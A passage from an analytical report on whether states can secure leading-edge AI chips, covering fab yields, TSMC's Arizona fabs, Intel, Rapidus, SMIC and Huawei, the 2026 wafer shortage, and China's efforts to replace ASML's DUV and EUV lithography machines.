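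The 32,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 50 megawatts at New Carlisle's ratio. Horinger or a single European gigafactory could finish the run in about five weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that frontier training is out of reach for states with little existing capability, but the size of the final run no longer seems a good reason to think so.

Fifty megawatts would still be too low a target for a state that wants to compete at the frontier. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms, and counts compute for experiments among the inputs to that work. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, many of which fail, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state with only enough hardware for the final training run would need someone else's methods, and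 leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

Some methods also help less in small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A state limited to small runs would then get less from published advances than the eight-month halving suggests.

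Efficiency gains are not a good reason to cut the target for public use either. CNAS found that growth in demand has outweighed them so far, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply. For its own sensitive workloads, a government can define a fixed list of tasks and recalculate each year how many accelerators they need. That number will probably fall. For frontier research, the leading developers' total fleets, at several gigawatts each, are a better guide to the size of the target than their training runs.

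## Leading-edge chip fabrication

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, which very few fabs can make. Only three companies make chips at 3 nm or below, and TSMC and Samsung run the only foundries that do so at scale, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. The third, Intel, has mostly made chips of its own design. A country without such a fab can persuade one of these companies to build there or back a producer of its own. China is doing the latter, although export controls prevent it from buying the best machines.

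### How a fab processes a wafer

A chip has billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, under many layers of metal wiring. The fab builds it from the bottom up by repeating a short cycle:

1. Deposit: a machine lays a thin film of material over the whole wafer.
2. Pattern: the fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto it. A chemical then washes away the resist in some places and leaves it in others.
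3. Etch: another machine removes the film wherever no resist protects it.
4. Implant: for the layers that form transistors, a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The fab then heats the wafer to repair the damage to the crystal.
5. Polish: the fab grinds the surface flat, because the next pattern would be out of focus on an uneven one.

A leading-edge wafer goes through hundreds of steps and typically spends three months or more in the fab. Small losses at each step compound. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.9 percent of the dies unharmed, 61 percent survive to the end. At 99.99 percent per step, 95 percent survive. The long cycle also slows learning, since an engineer who changes an early step may wait months to see the effect on finished chips.

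To reach this precision, a fab needs its own process recipe as well as the machines. McKinsey Global Institute notes that a small group of vendors sells the same equipment worldwide at similar prices, but each fab has to work out the exact temperatures, gas flows, doses and times for every step. The steps interact, so a slightly thicker film may need a longer etch. Two machines of the same model can also behave differently. Much of this knowledge is in the heads of engineers who have seen a particular fault before.

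*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that 87 percent of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, where most of its direct suppliers also have factories. A TSMC executive calls this a "one-hour" ecosystem because a fab can get almost anything it needs within an hour.

### Yield and large dies

Suppose that dust and process faults leave D fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide the die into n tiny squares, each with a probability of A × D / n of containing a defect. All n squares are clean with probability (1 − A × D / n)ⁿ, and as n grows this approaches

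Y = exp(−A × D)

An 814 mm² (8.14 cm²) die has a yield of exp(−0.407), or about 67 percent, at 0.05 defects per cm², and exp(−1.628), or about 20 percent, at 0.2 defects per cm². The table compares this die with one of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor. The last column gives the number of wafers needed to make the 833,000 accelerator dies in the earlier one-gigawatt example.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 100 mm² die | Yield, 814 mm² die | Good large dies per wafer | Wafers for one gigawatt |
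|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 42 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 28 | 30,000 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 | 67,000 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.7% | 1 | 770,000 |

A new entrant at 0.2 defects per cm² could run a decent business making phone chips, with yields 13 percentage points below the leader's. If it made large AI dies, it would need more than three times the leader's wafers and fab capacity for the same output. At 0.5 defects per cm², large dies would not be viable.

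Chip designers can reduce losses from defects by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks active. Designers can also use smaller dies. A quarter-size die of about 204 mm² yields 67 percent at 0.2 defects per cm², the same as the full-size die at 0.05. A weaker fab could therefore waste no more silicon than a strong one making full-size dies if it tested the small dies and joined four good ones. But that requires more packaging, and moving data between dies takes power and time.

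The formula is also only an approximation. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than it predicts. But a new process often has systematic faults, such as a pattern that never etches properly, and these can ruin far more dies than random defects do.

### Three routes compared

The main attempts to make advanced logic outside Taiwan and South Korea are at very different stages.

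| | TSMC in Arizona | Intel (United States) | Rapidus (Japan) | SMIC with Huawei (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process and date | 4 nm since late 2024; 3 nm due in 2027 | 18A, its rival to TSMC's newest processes, since late 2025 | 2 nm planned for 2027 | 7 nm by 2023; a roughly 5 nm-class process by late 2025 |
| Yield | Comparable to Taiwan's | Reportedly up to 85% in mid-2026, on small dies | Working test transistors in July 2025 | Reportedly about 40% on AI chips in early 2025 |
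| Cost | Between 10% and 140% more per wafer than in Taiwan | Foundry operating loss of $13.4 billion in 2024 | About ¥5 trillion to reach volume production | Prices reportedly 40–50% above TSMC's in early 2024 |
| What stays foreign | Ownership, process research, many engineers and materials | EUV machines, many materials | IBM's technology, EUV machines | Many installed machines and their spare parts |

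### Hosting a foreign leader: TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix for an American fab in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion. The plan had grown to $65 billion by March 2025, when the company added $100 billion, and it added another $100 billion in July 2026. That brought the total to $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to NIST, the US standards agency. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump put the total at $365 billion when work on the fab began on 4 December 2026, but that TSMC said the total had not changed.

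Only the first fab makes chips so far. TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025 and was installing equipment there in October 2026. It now expects to start volume production of 3 nm chips there in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's earnings call. The third fab, for 2 nm and a successor called A16, is due to receive equipment in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC aims for volume production there by the end of the decade. The fifth fab has no public production date.

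TSMC's Arizona fabs are years behind its fabs in Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators need 3 nm dies, which the Arizona fabs can't make until 2027, nearly five years after TSMC began making them in Taiwan. Once TSMC has completed all the fabs it has announced, about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and more advanced nodes will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. That capacity would be a large reserve if production in Taiwan stopped, but nobody has set a date for completing it.

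Early yields were good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said the first fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. But Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had already run the 4 nm process in Taiwan for more than two years, and that most of the early dies were around 100 mm², while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia dies close to 800 mm². Small dies are easier to make at high yield, as the table of yields shows. More recent evidence is somewhat stronger. The City of Phoenix describes yields as comparable to Taiwan's, and by late 2026 Nvidia was among the site's customers, according to ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026).

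Much of the skill behind these yields still comes from Taiwanese engineers on temporary assignment. TSMC sent more than 1,000 of them to Arizona for three years, and many of their assignments were close to ending in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). The site employs a little over 3,500 people, so the engineers make up more than a quarter of the workforce if that total includes them. TSMC may extend some of the assignments, but the local supply of experienced staff is limited and visas are slow.

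The fab also relies on suppliers in Asia for most raw materials. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on an outside company, Linde. Patel and colleagues describe a 2025 outage at Linde's plant that sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. Finished wafers had to go to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*.

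If Taiwan were cut off, the 4 nm line could probably keep running as long as its materials and spare parts lasted. Moving to newer processes would be much harder, since TSMC develops them in Taiwan. Taiwan's government also has a reason to keep the newest technology at home. It takes pride in TSMC as a "silicon shield", and many Taiwanese fear that moving advanced production abroad would weaken the island's position.

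Few countries can choose this route. TSMC's fabs in Japan and Germany are for much older 28 and 16 nm processes. Patel and colleagues describe a reported plan for an advanced fab in the United Arab Emirates, but the talks reportedly collapsed because the US government wanted sovereign control over the site. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in June 2025 that the company had no plans to build in the Middle East.

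### Why estimates of the extra cost differ so much

TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) gives the lowest estimate, finding that a wafer costs TSMC less than 10 percent more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan. American labour is far more expensive, but labour is under 2 percent of the total cost. Equipment accounts for well over two-thirds and costs about the same everywhere.

A reader then pointed out that the firm's own cost model showed a gap of more than double. Dan Hutcheson, who wrote the estimate, explained in The Chip Insider that he had compared two hypothetical fabs of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment. The model instead compared Arizona with an existing fab in Tainan, where TSMC has already written off much of the early cost.

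Differences in the age of fabs can produce most of this gap. Suppose a wafer from a new Taiwanese fab costs 100, of which 67 is for equipment, and one from a new Arizona fab costs 110. Once the Taiwanese fab has written off three-quarters of its equipment, its equipment cost per wafer falls to 17 and its total cost to 50. A wafer from a new Arizona fab then costs 2.2 times as much, although the difference due to location is still 10 percent.

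Size matters too. Zuhair, in *TSMC’s U.S. Expansion Crushes the Company’s Chip Margins*, describes figures from SemiAnalysis in which depreciation, the yearly charge for buildings and equipment, is about four times higher per wafer in the United States. One reason is low output, as with the small national fab in the earlier example. The same figures show gross margins almost eight times lower. The estimate of 2.4 times attributed to SemiAnalysis is what a fall in gross margin from 62 to 8 percent would imply at an unchanged price:

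(100 − 8) / (100 − 62) ≈ 2.4

A later TechInsights series, *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), examines the effects of location, fab size and fab age separately. The effect of location is the relevant one for a government deciding where to build a new fab, because the fab would be new wherever it was built.

That effect is probably more than 10 percent. TSMC's finance chief says that a fab costs four to five times as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). In McKinsey Global Institute's model of a 28 nm fab, construction makes up 10 to 15 percent of a wafer's lifetime cost, so building in the United States would add 30 to 60 percent to that cost. Construction should be a smaller share at the leading edge, where equipment is more expensive, but the finance chief's claim is still hard to reconcile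 with an effect of only 10 percent. Taiwan's Commercial Times, as cited by TrendForce, puts the increase at 28 percent even with the American fab at full capacity.

TSMC can afford the extra cost of its overseas fabs, which it expects to reduce its gross margin from about 66 percent by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. The Arizona business lost money for four years but made a profit of NT$36 billion (about $1.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). Depreciation had begun to reduce the Arizona business's earnings by the second quarter.

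A state buying compute can also afford it. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, the 55,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt site cost $1.1 billion, out of about $50 billion for the whole site. Paying 2.4 times as much for the wafers would make the site only 3 percent more expensive. The time it takes to get a fab running is a more serious problem than its price. McKinsey Global Institute finds that fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, while American and European fabs take about 24 months.

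### Reviving or founding a national producer

Intel led the industry for decades, then fell behind and began paying TSMC to make some of its processors. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the company in August 2025, and Intel's 18A process went into volume production in Arizona later that year. According to press reports that TrendForce collected in July 2026, yields had risen from 65 percent to as much as 85 percent, and Intel was moving 80 to 90 percent of the main dies for its Nova Lake processors in-house instead of buying them from TSMC.

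These yields probably refer to processors for personal computers, which have small dies. Since yield falls exponentially with area, a yield on one die can be converted into a yield on another:

large-die yield = (small-die yield)^(large area / small area)

If Intel's dies measure about 100 mm², a 65 percent yield would correspond to a 3 percent yield on an 814 mm² die, and an 85 percent yield would correspond to 27 percent. A 27 percent yield would be enough to make large AI dies at a high cost, but it is still far below the 67 percent in the earlier example. Intel would do better with designs that use several smaller dies.

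Intel also needs outside customers, because its own processors may not fill enough fabs to pay for each new process. In July 2025 it warned that it might stop developing 14A, the successor to 18A, if no major customer committed to it.

Japan's government and a group of large Japanese companies set up Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips, when the country's most advanced logic fabs were at about 40 nm. IBM provides the process technology and trained many Rapidus engineers in New York State. By 2025, the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, roughly a third of what Rapidus expected to need before volume production.

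In July 2025 Rapidus showed working 2 nm transistors from its pilot line in Hokkaido. This is much weaker evidence of progress than a good yield, because a large die needs billions of transistors to work at once. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time, where other fabs often use batches. It argues that this gives its engineers faster feedback, which, if so, would help with the slowest part of catching up. But a young process with 0.5 defects per cm² would yield about one good large die per wafer, so 2027 is a more realistic date for small chips than for large accelerators.

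Even a well-funded fab project seems to need an experienced operator. Elon Musk plans to build his own fabs, called Terafab. By October 2026 TSMC was in talks about using some of the project's capacity, and Wei said TSMC would have to run any fab involved, according to 张.

### Building under export controls: SMIC and Huawei

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with DUV machines in several passes per layer. The extra passes raise cost and the chance of defects. Xataka On's *TSMC Has Always Claimed Making Chips in the U.S. Is More Expensive* recounts that TechInsights revealed SMIC and Huawei had made 7 nm chips. TechInsights found one in a 2023 Huawei phone, and in late 2025 it found a chip made with a roughly 5 nm-class SMIC process in a newer model.

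AI chips are a harder test of a fab than phone chips. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator at about 40 percent, double that of a year earlier. If all the losses happened in the fab, that yield would mean 0.13 to 0.15 defects per cm² on dies of 600 to 700 mm². That would put SMIC well behind TSMC, but not hopelessly so.

A US export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 80 percent of the peak performance of an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s, slightly less than the Stargate site in Abilene alone had by May 2026. Ascend sales figures from 2024 and 2025 may overstate SMIC's output, because some of the chips contained dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary.

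The Chinese route is the worst of the three on yield, and probably on cost. Its advantage is that no foreign company has to approve each wafer. SMIC still depends on many installed foreign machines, so its buffer time depends on spare parts and on how quickly Chinese toolmakers can replace those machines. The Chinese government can also make weak chips easier to sell. McKinsey Global Institute mentions reported rebates of up to 50 percent on electricity for customers that buy Chinese chips.

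### The wafer shortage of 2026

A country that buys wafers instead of making its own faces a long queue. TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS. By the end of that year, utilization was near or above 100 percent, partly because the company delayed maintenance to keep machines running. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and they had booked all the capacity of its fourth Arizona fab before TSMC broke ground on it. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its largest customers.

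The shortage began with decisions made years earlier. During the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet them and were left with excess capacity when the duplicate orders disappeared. TSMC then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. Wei has said that he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real, and that expanding carelessly would be "a big disaster". Most of a fab's cost is equipment that TSMC must pay for even if no one orders wafers. TSMC also reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

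TSMC has since become bolder, with plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and considerably more in later years, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). It has nearly 25 building projects under way and will build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. It has also sent a team to the United States to check that its customers' data centres are being built and will have power.

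Even so, the outlook for buyers worsened during the year. In October TSMC said supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, although Wei had earlier thought it might catch up in 2027. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year, while the computing power of the AI chips produced has more than tripled each year. An additional 3 nm fab it announced for Tainan in October will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028. A government that decides now to buy leading-edge wafers may therefore wait about as long as it would for a new fab, unless an existing customer gives up its place.

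## Lithography machines, other chipmaking tools and design software

Every leading-edge fab has to buy its EUV machines from ASML. The most advanced cost more than $200 million each, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). China has never received an EUV machine, because the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the first sale in 2019. To make advanced chips without foreign permission, a country would have to replace ASML and its suppliers, several other toolmakers, and the companies that sell chip-design software. China is trying to replace all of them, so its progress is the best available evidence of how long that takes.

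### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

ASML's machines make 13.5 nm light from tin because no lamp or laser can directly produce enough of it. A generator shoots 50,000 to 60,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a near-vacuum. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, which gives the next pulse a larger target. That second, much stronger pulse turns the tin into a plasma, a gas so hot (around 200,000°C) that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

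Air and glass both absorb EUV light. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely made layers, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and still reflects only about 70 percent of the light. In a standard machine, four mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, a patterned mirror that carries the design of one layer. Six more shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. Including the mask, that makes 11 reflections:

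0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

Only about 12 of the 600 watts that a current source delivers would therefore reach the wafer. ASML does not publish the real figure.

The mask and wafer move together past a narrow slit of light, so the machine scans the image across each part of the wafer in turn. The light changes the photoresist where it lands. A moving table called the wafer stage positions the wafer to within a nanometre and adjusts its position 20,000 times a second. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* names the main supplier of each part of the machine.

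| Part | Main supplier | Country |
|---|---|---|
| High-power laser | Trumpf | Germany |
| Light source | Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013 | United States |
| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |
| Mask handling | ASML's Connecticut site | United States |
| Wafer handling and stage | VDL | Netherlands |
| Final assembly | ASML | Netherlands |

The Netherlands could not build this machine alone. Either Germany or the United States could stop production by withholding parts, which weakens the idea that ASML gives the Dutch government leverage of its own. A newcomer couldn't buy the same optics, because the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. ASML would also struggle to expand production quickly, since Zeiss needs a year to make the optical system for the newest type of machine, High-NA.

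### Why source power sets output

A wafer needs a certain amount of light, and a weaker source takes longer to deliver it. If a machine spends t seconds per wafer on movement and needs E joules of light from a source of P watts, then

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (t + E/P)

ASML's recent machines process about 220 wafers an hour with a 600-watt source, according to TechSpot. heise's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML plans to reach 330 an hour by 2030 with 1,000 watts. Solving the formula for these two cases gives t ≈ 2.7 seconds and E ≈ 8,200 joules. With these values, the formula predicts 101 wafers an hour for a 250-watt source, about a fifth below the 125 that ASML reported when it reached that power in 2018.

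Manufacturers' throughput figures assume a fairly low dose of light. Fabs often use a higher dose to get cleaner edges, which is probably why Patel assumed only 75 wafers an hour for the 3 nm process.

### Parts and service as a means of pressure

Exploding tin droplets in an EUV machine gradually dirty its collector mirror. A stream of gas removes most of the tin, but operators still have to replace the collector after "well over a year", according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. If collectors last 15 months, a fab with 30 machines needs two new ones every month. Without replacements, the old collectors would gradually reflect less light and the fab's output would fall.

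Fabs also depend on ASML's engineers, who work in shifts around the clock. Local teams solve about 95 percent of problems, and specialists elsewhere handle the rest. Service and upgrades for installed machines brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025.

A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on new sales, reduces a fab's existing output. The United States restricted servicing in October 2022, when new export rules led American toolmakers to withdraw engineers from YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by banning both sales of immersion DUV machines and servicing of installed ones for SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the act was still a bill in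 August 2026, and that Chinese fabs were already preparing by using independent engineers and unofficial spare parts.

Such pressure can also speed up the search for substitutes. About half of YMTC's equipment came from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and the company is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

### Printing finer features with older light

SMIC makes its advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, which shine 193 nm light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure, when the lines and gaps are equally wide, is

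width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. With k = 0.3, an immersion machine (NA 1.35) prints lines of about 43 nm, a standard EUV machine (NA 0.33) about 12 nm, and a High-NA machine (NA 0.55) about 7 nm.

To get below 43 nm with DUV light, a fab can divide one pattern between two masks. It prints and etches the first set of lines with wide gaps, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps, which gives lines of about 21 nm. The two exposures must align closely. ASML's best immersion machine has an alignment error, or overlay, of 2.5 nm, which would turn two 21 nm gaps into one of 18.5 nm and one of 23.5 nm. In December 2025 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, won a government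 contract for a simpler DUV machine with a specified overlay of 15 nm, which would nearly close every second gap.

Another method avoids some of the alignment problem. The fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the process produces four walls for each original line. But the result is always a set of parallel lines, so the fab still needs further well-aligned exposures to cut them into a useful circuit.

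The machines are not the main extra cost of using DUV instead of EUV. If a chip needs 20 EUV exposures and a fab replaces each with three DUV exposures, each wafer needs 60 DUV exposures. ASML's best immersion DUV machine runs at 330 wafers an hour, so these take 0.18 machine-hours per wafer. The 20 EUV exposures would take half that, 0.09 machine-hours, at 220 wafers an hour. But an immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, less than half the price of an EUV machine, so the lithography cost per wafer is about the same.

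The larger penalty comes from the steps that accompany each exposure. If each of the 40 additional exposures adds five other steps, such as coating, developing and etching, the wafer goes through 200 more steps. If each step leaves 99.9 percent of dies unharmed, only 82 percent survive all 200 (0.999²⁰⁰), before any losses from misalignment. The extra steps also take up clean-room space and keep each wafer in the fab longer. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields on SMIC's newest DUV process will be too low for large AI dies, even though the process works for phone chips.

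### China's own immersion machines

China has partly protected itself by stockpiling DUV machines. It imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, and accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024. Domestic machines would let SMIC expand, and keep operating if it lost ASML's servicing.

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026. It absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML supplied 131 in 2025 (fnnews, 2026). The first Chinese machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will test them on their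 production lines.

If they worked as well as ASML's, five machines could process more than 200,000 wafers a year at 60 exposures per wafer. This assumes each machine runs 90 percent of the time at 330 wafers an hour, which gives 2.6 million exposures a year. But nobody has published the speed or overlay of the Chinese machines. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design that SMIC began testing in 2025 with an ASML model from 2008, and Reuters' source said Aishengna's machine was still far from matching ASML's. Evidence on performance would therefore be more informative than the number of machines delivered.

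The machines also contain foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited production in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

SMEE says more than 90 percent of the key components in its lithography systems for wafer production are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But losing one irreplaceable foreign part would still stop production, and SMEE has mostly sold less demanding machines.

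### The EUV prototype and its light source

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team that included former ASML engineers finished the machine early that year, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team used parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction, and about 100 young engineers took components apart to learn how to copy them. Huawei coordinates the wider project.

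The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By August 2026 there was no report that the machine had exposed a wafer. In October Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

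Optics are one obstacle. A Chinese research institute got EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors were less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's. Progress on the light source is easier to measure. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt source that it described as 90 percent domestic (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Another source, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, reached about 100 watts, according to Chinese media cited by Asia Times. The table uses the earlier formula to estimate how many wafers an hour each source could support in a machine otherwise as good as ASML's.

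| Light source | Date | EUV power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's first prototype | 2010 | 1 W | Under 1 (estimate) |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | 15 W | About 7 (estimate) |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Late 2025 | About 100 W | About 40 (estimate) |
| ASML at the start of volume production | 2018 | 250 W | 125 |
| ASML's current machines | 2026 | 600 W | About 220 |
| ASML demonstration | April 2025 | 1,000 W | 330, planned for 2030 |

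Langdao's source is 2.5 percent as powerful as a current commercial one. Patel estimates that three and a half EUV machines can print the wafers for a one-gigawatt site in a year. With 15-watt sources, the same work would take more than 100 machines.

Langdao's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). A fab would need the source to run for months. It is unclear whether the listed model was the one on display, but if it was, the displayed source turns about 1.5 percent of the laser's power into EUV light. A team under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, has reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42 percent, and commercial use requires 5.5 percent.

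The Harbin team's light source is much more powerful, but its method may not scale. It uses a laser to vaporise the tin and then an electric discharge to heat it. The Chip Insider says that sources of this type are cost-effective for inspection but not for lithography, and that only one EUV lithography machine with such a source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011.

### How long replacement might take

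Langdao expects to commercialise its light source within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Both forecasts could be right, because Langdao's covers only the light source, and a machine also needs mirrors, stages, masks and years of testing in a fab. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

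AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, gives the most explicit reasoning. One of its methods matches each Chinese machine to an ASML machine of similar maturity and adds the time that ASML's technology then took to reach commercial use:

forecast year = year of Chinese machine + (year of commercial use − year of similar ASML machine)

It rates the 2025 EUV prototype as comparable to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008. TSMC first used EUV for 5 nm production in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those machines, and adding the same interval to 2025 gives a forecast of 2037–2039. For immersion DUV machines that can support 7 nm production, the same method gives 2033–2036.

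The forecast rests on the history of one company, ASML, and on a rough judgement about which machines are similar. China can also avoid ASML's dead ends, such as trying xenon before settling on tin. Former ASML employees and second-hand parts save more time, and the Chinese government can pay for work that has no early commercial return. AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could speed up software, simulation and experiments by an uncertain amount. ASML had no such help, so the forecast dates may be somewhat late.

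Other differences would slow China down. ASML began with Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already leaders in their fields, and it worked with the world's best chipmakers. Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. One Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about a customer that had kept an SMEE machine for a year without getting it to work properly. This may change, because since the end of 2025 China has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new fab capacity from domestic suppliers.

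The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV. It expects high-volume production of Chinese DUV machines within two to five years, but considers Chinese EUV machines unlikely within ten. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that assessments from UBS and Zeiss put Chinese EUV 10 to 15 years away. The DUV forecasts are closer than they look, because a company can produce many machines before a fab can use them to make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale. A few working chips from Chinese EUV machines seem possible by about 2030, but commercial production by then looks very unlikely.

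A country that can't buy from ASML may also accept a machine that TSMC or any other customer would reject. If China could run a complete machine reliably on a 100-watt light source, it would need about 20 machines to print the wafers for a gigawatt of chips in a year, compared with three and a half of ASML's. Those machines could still give China a supply of advanced chips.

### Etching, deposition, inspection and mask-making

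China has done better with other fab tools. Domestic suppliers won 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Their share was above 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent in measurement, and 18 percent in lithography, mostly for older processes and packaging. Naura, whose products include etching and deposition tools, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025.

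These shares measure purchases, including those for older fabs, so they overstate what China could do at the leading edge. SMIC and CXMT lost significant yield when they used domestic tools, according to Nikkei Asia. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Even so, China already makes working etching and deposition tools, so the remaining problems there appear to be quality and scale.

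Outside China, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in etching and deposition. A buyer that loses one of these suppliers can often switch to another, though it then has to readjust its process. Supply is more concentrated for several less familiar tools.

Inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. They matter most to a newcomer, which can't improve its yield until it knows where the defects come from. The American company KLA has more than half of this market.

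Coater-developers spread photoresist evenly over the wafer and wash away the unwanted parts after exposure. They work directly alongside the lithography machine, so a fault in one stops both. Tokyo Electron sells about 90% of coater-developers and nearly all of those used with EUV lithography.

Mask makers draw each pattern with electron beams, which is slow because a mask contains billions of shapes. IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company, makes a machine that speeds this up by using more than 250,000 beams at once, and NuFlare of Japan is its main competitor. Lasertec, also Japanese, is the only supplier of machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light. A flaw in a mask appears in every die printed with it, so a country that copied ASML's machine would still need a source of accurate masks.

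### Chip-design software

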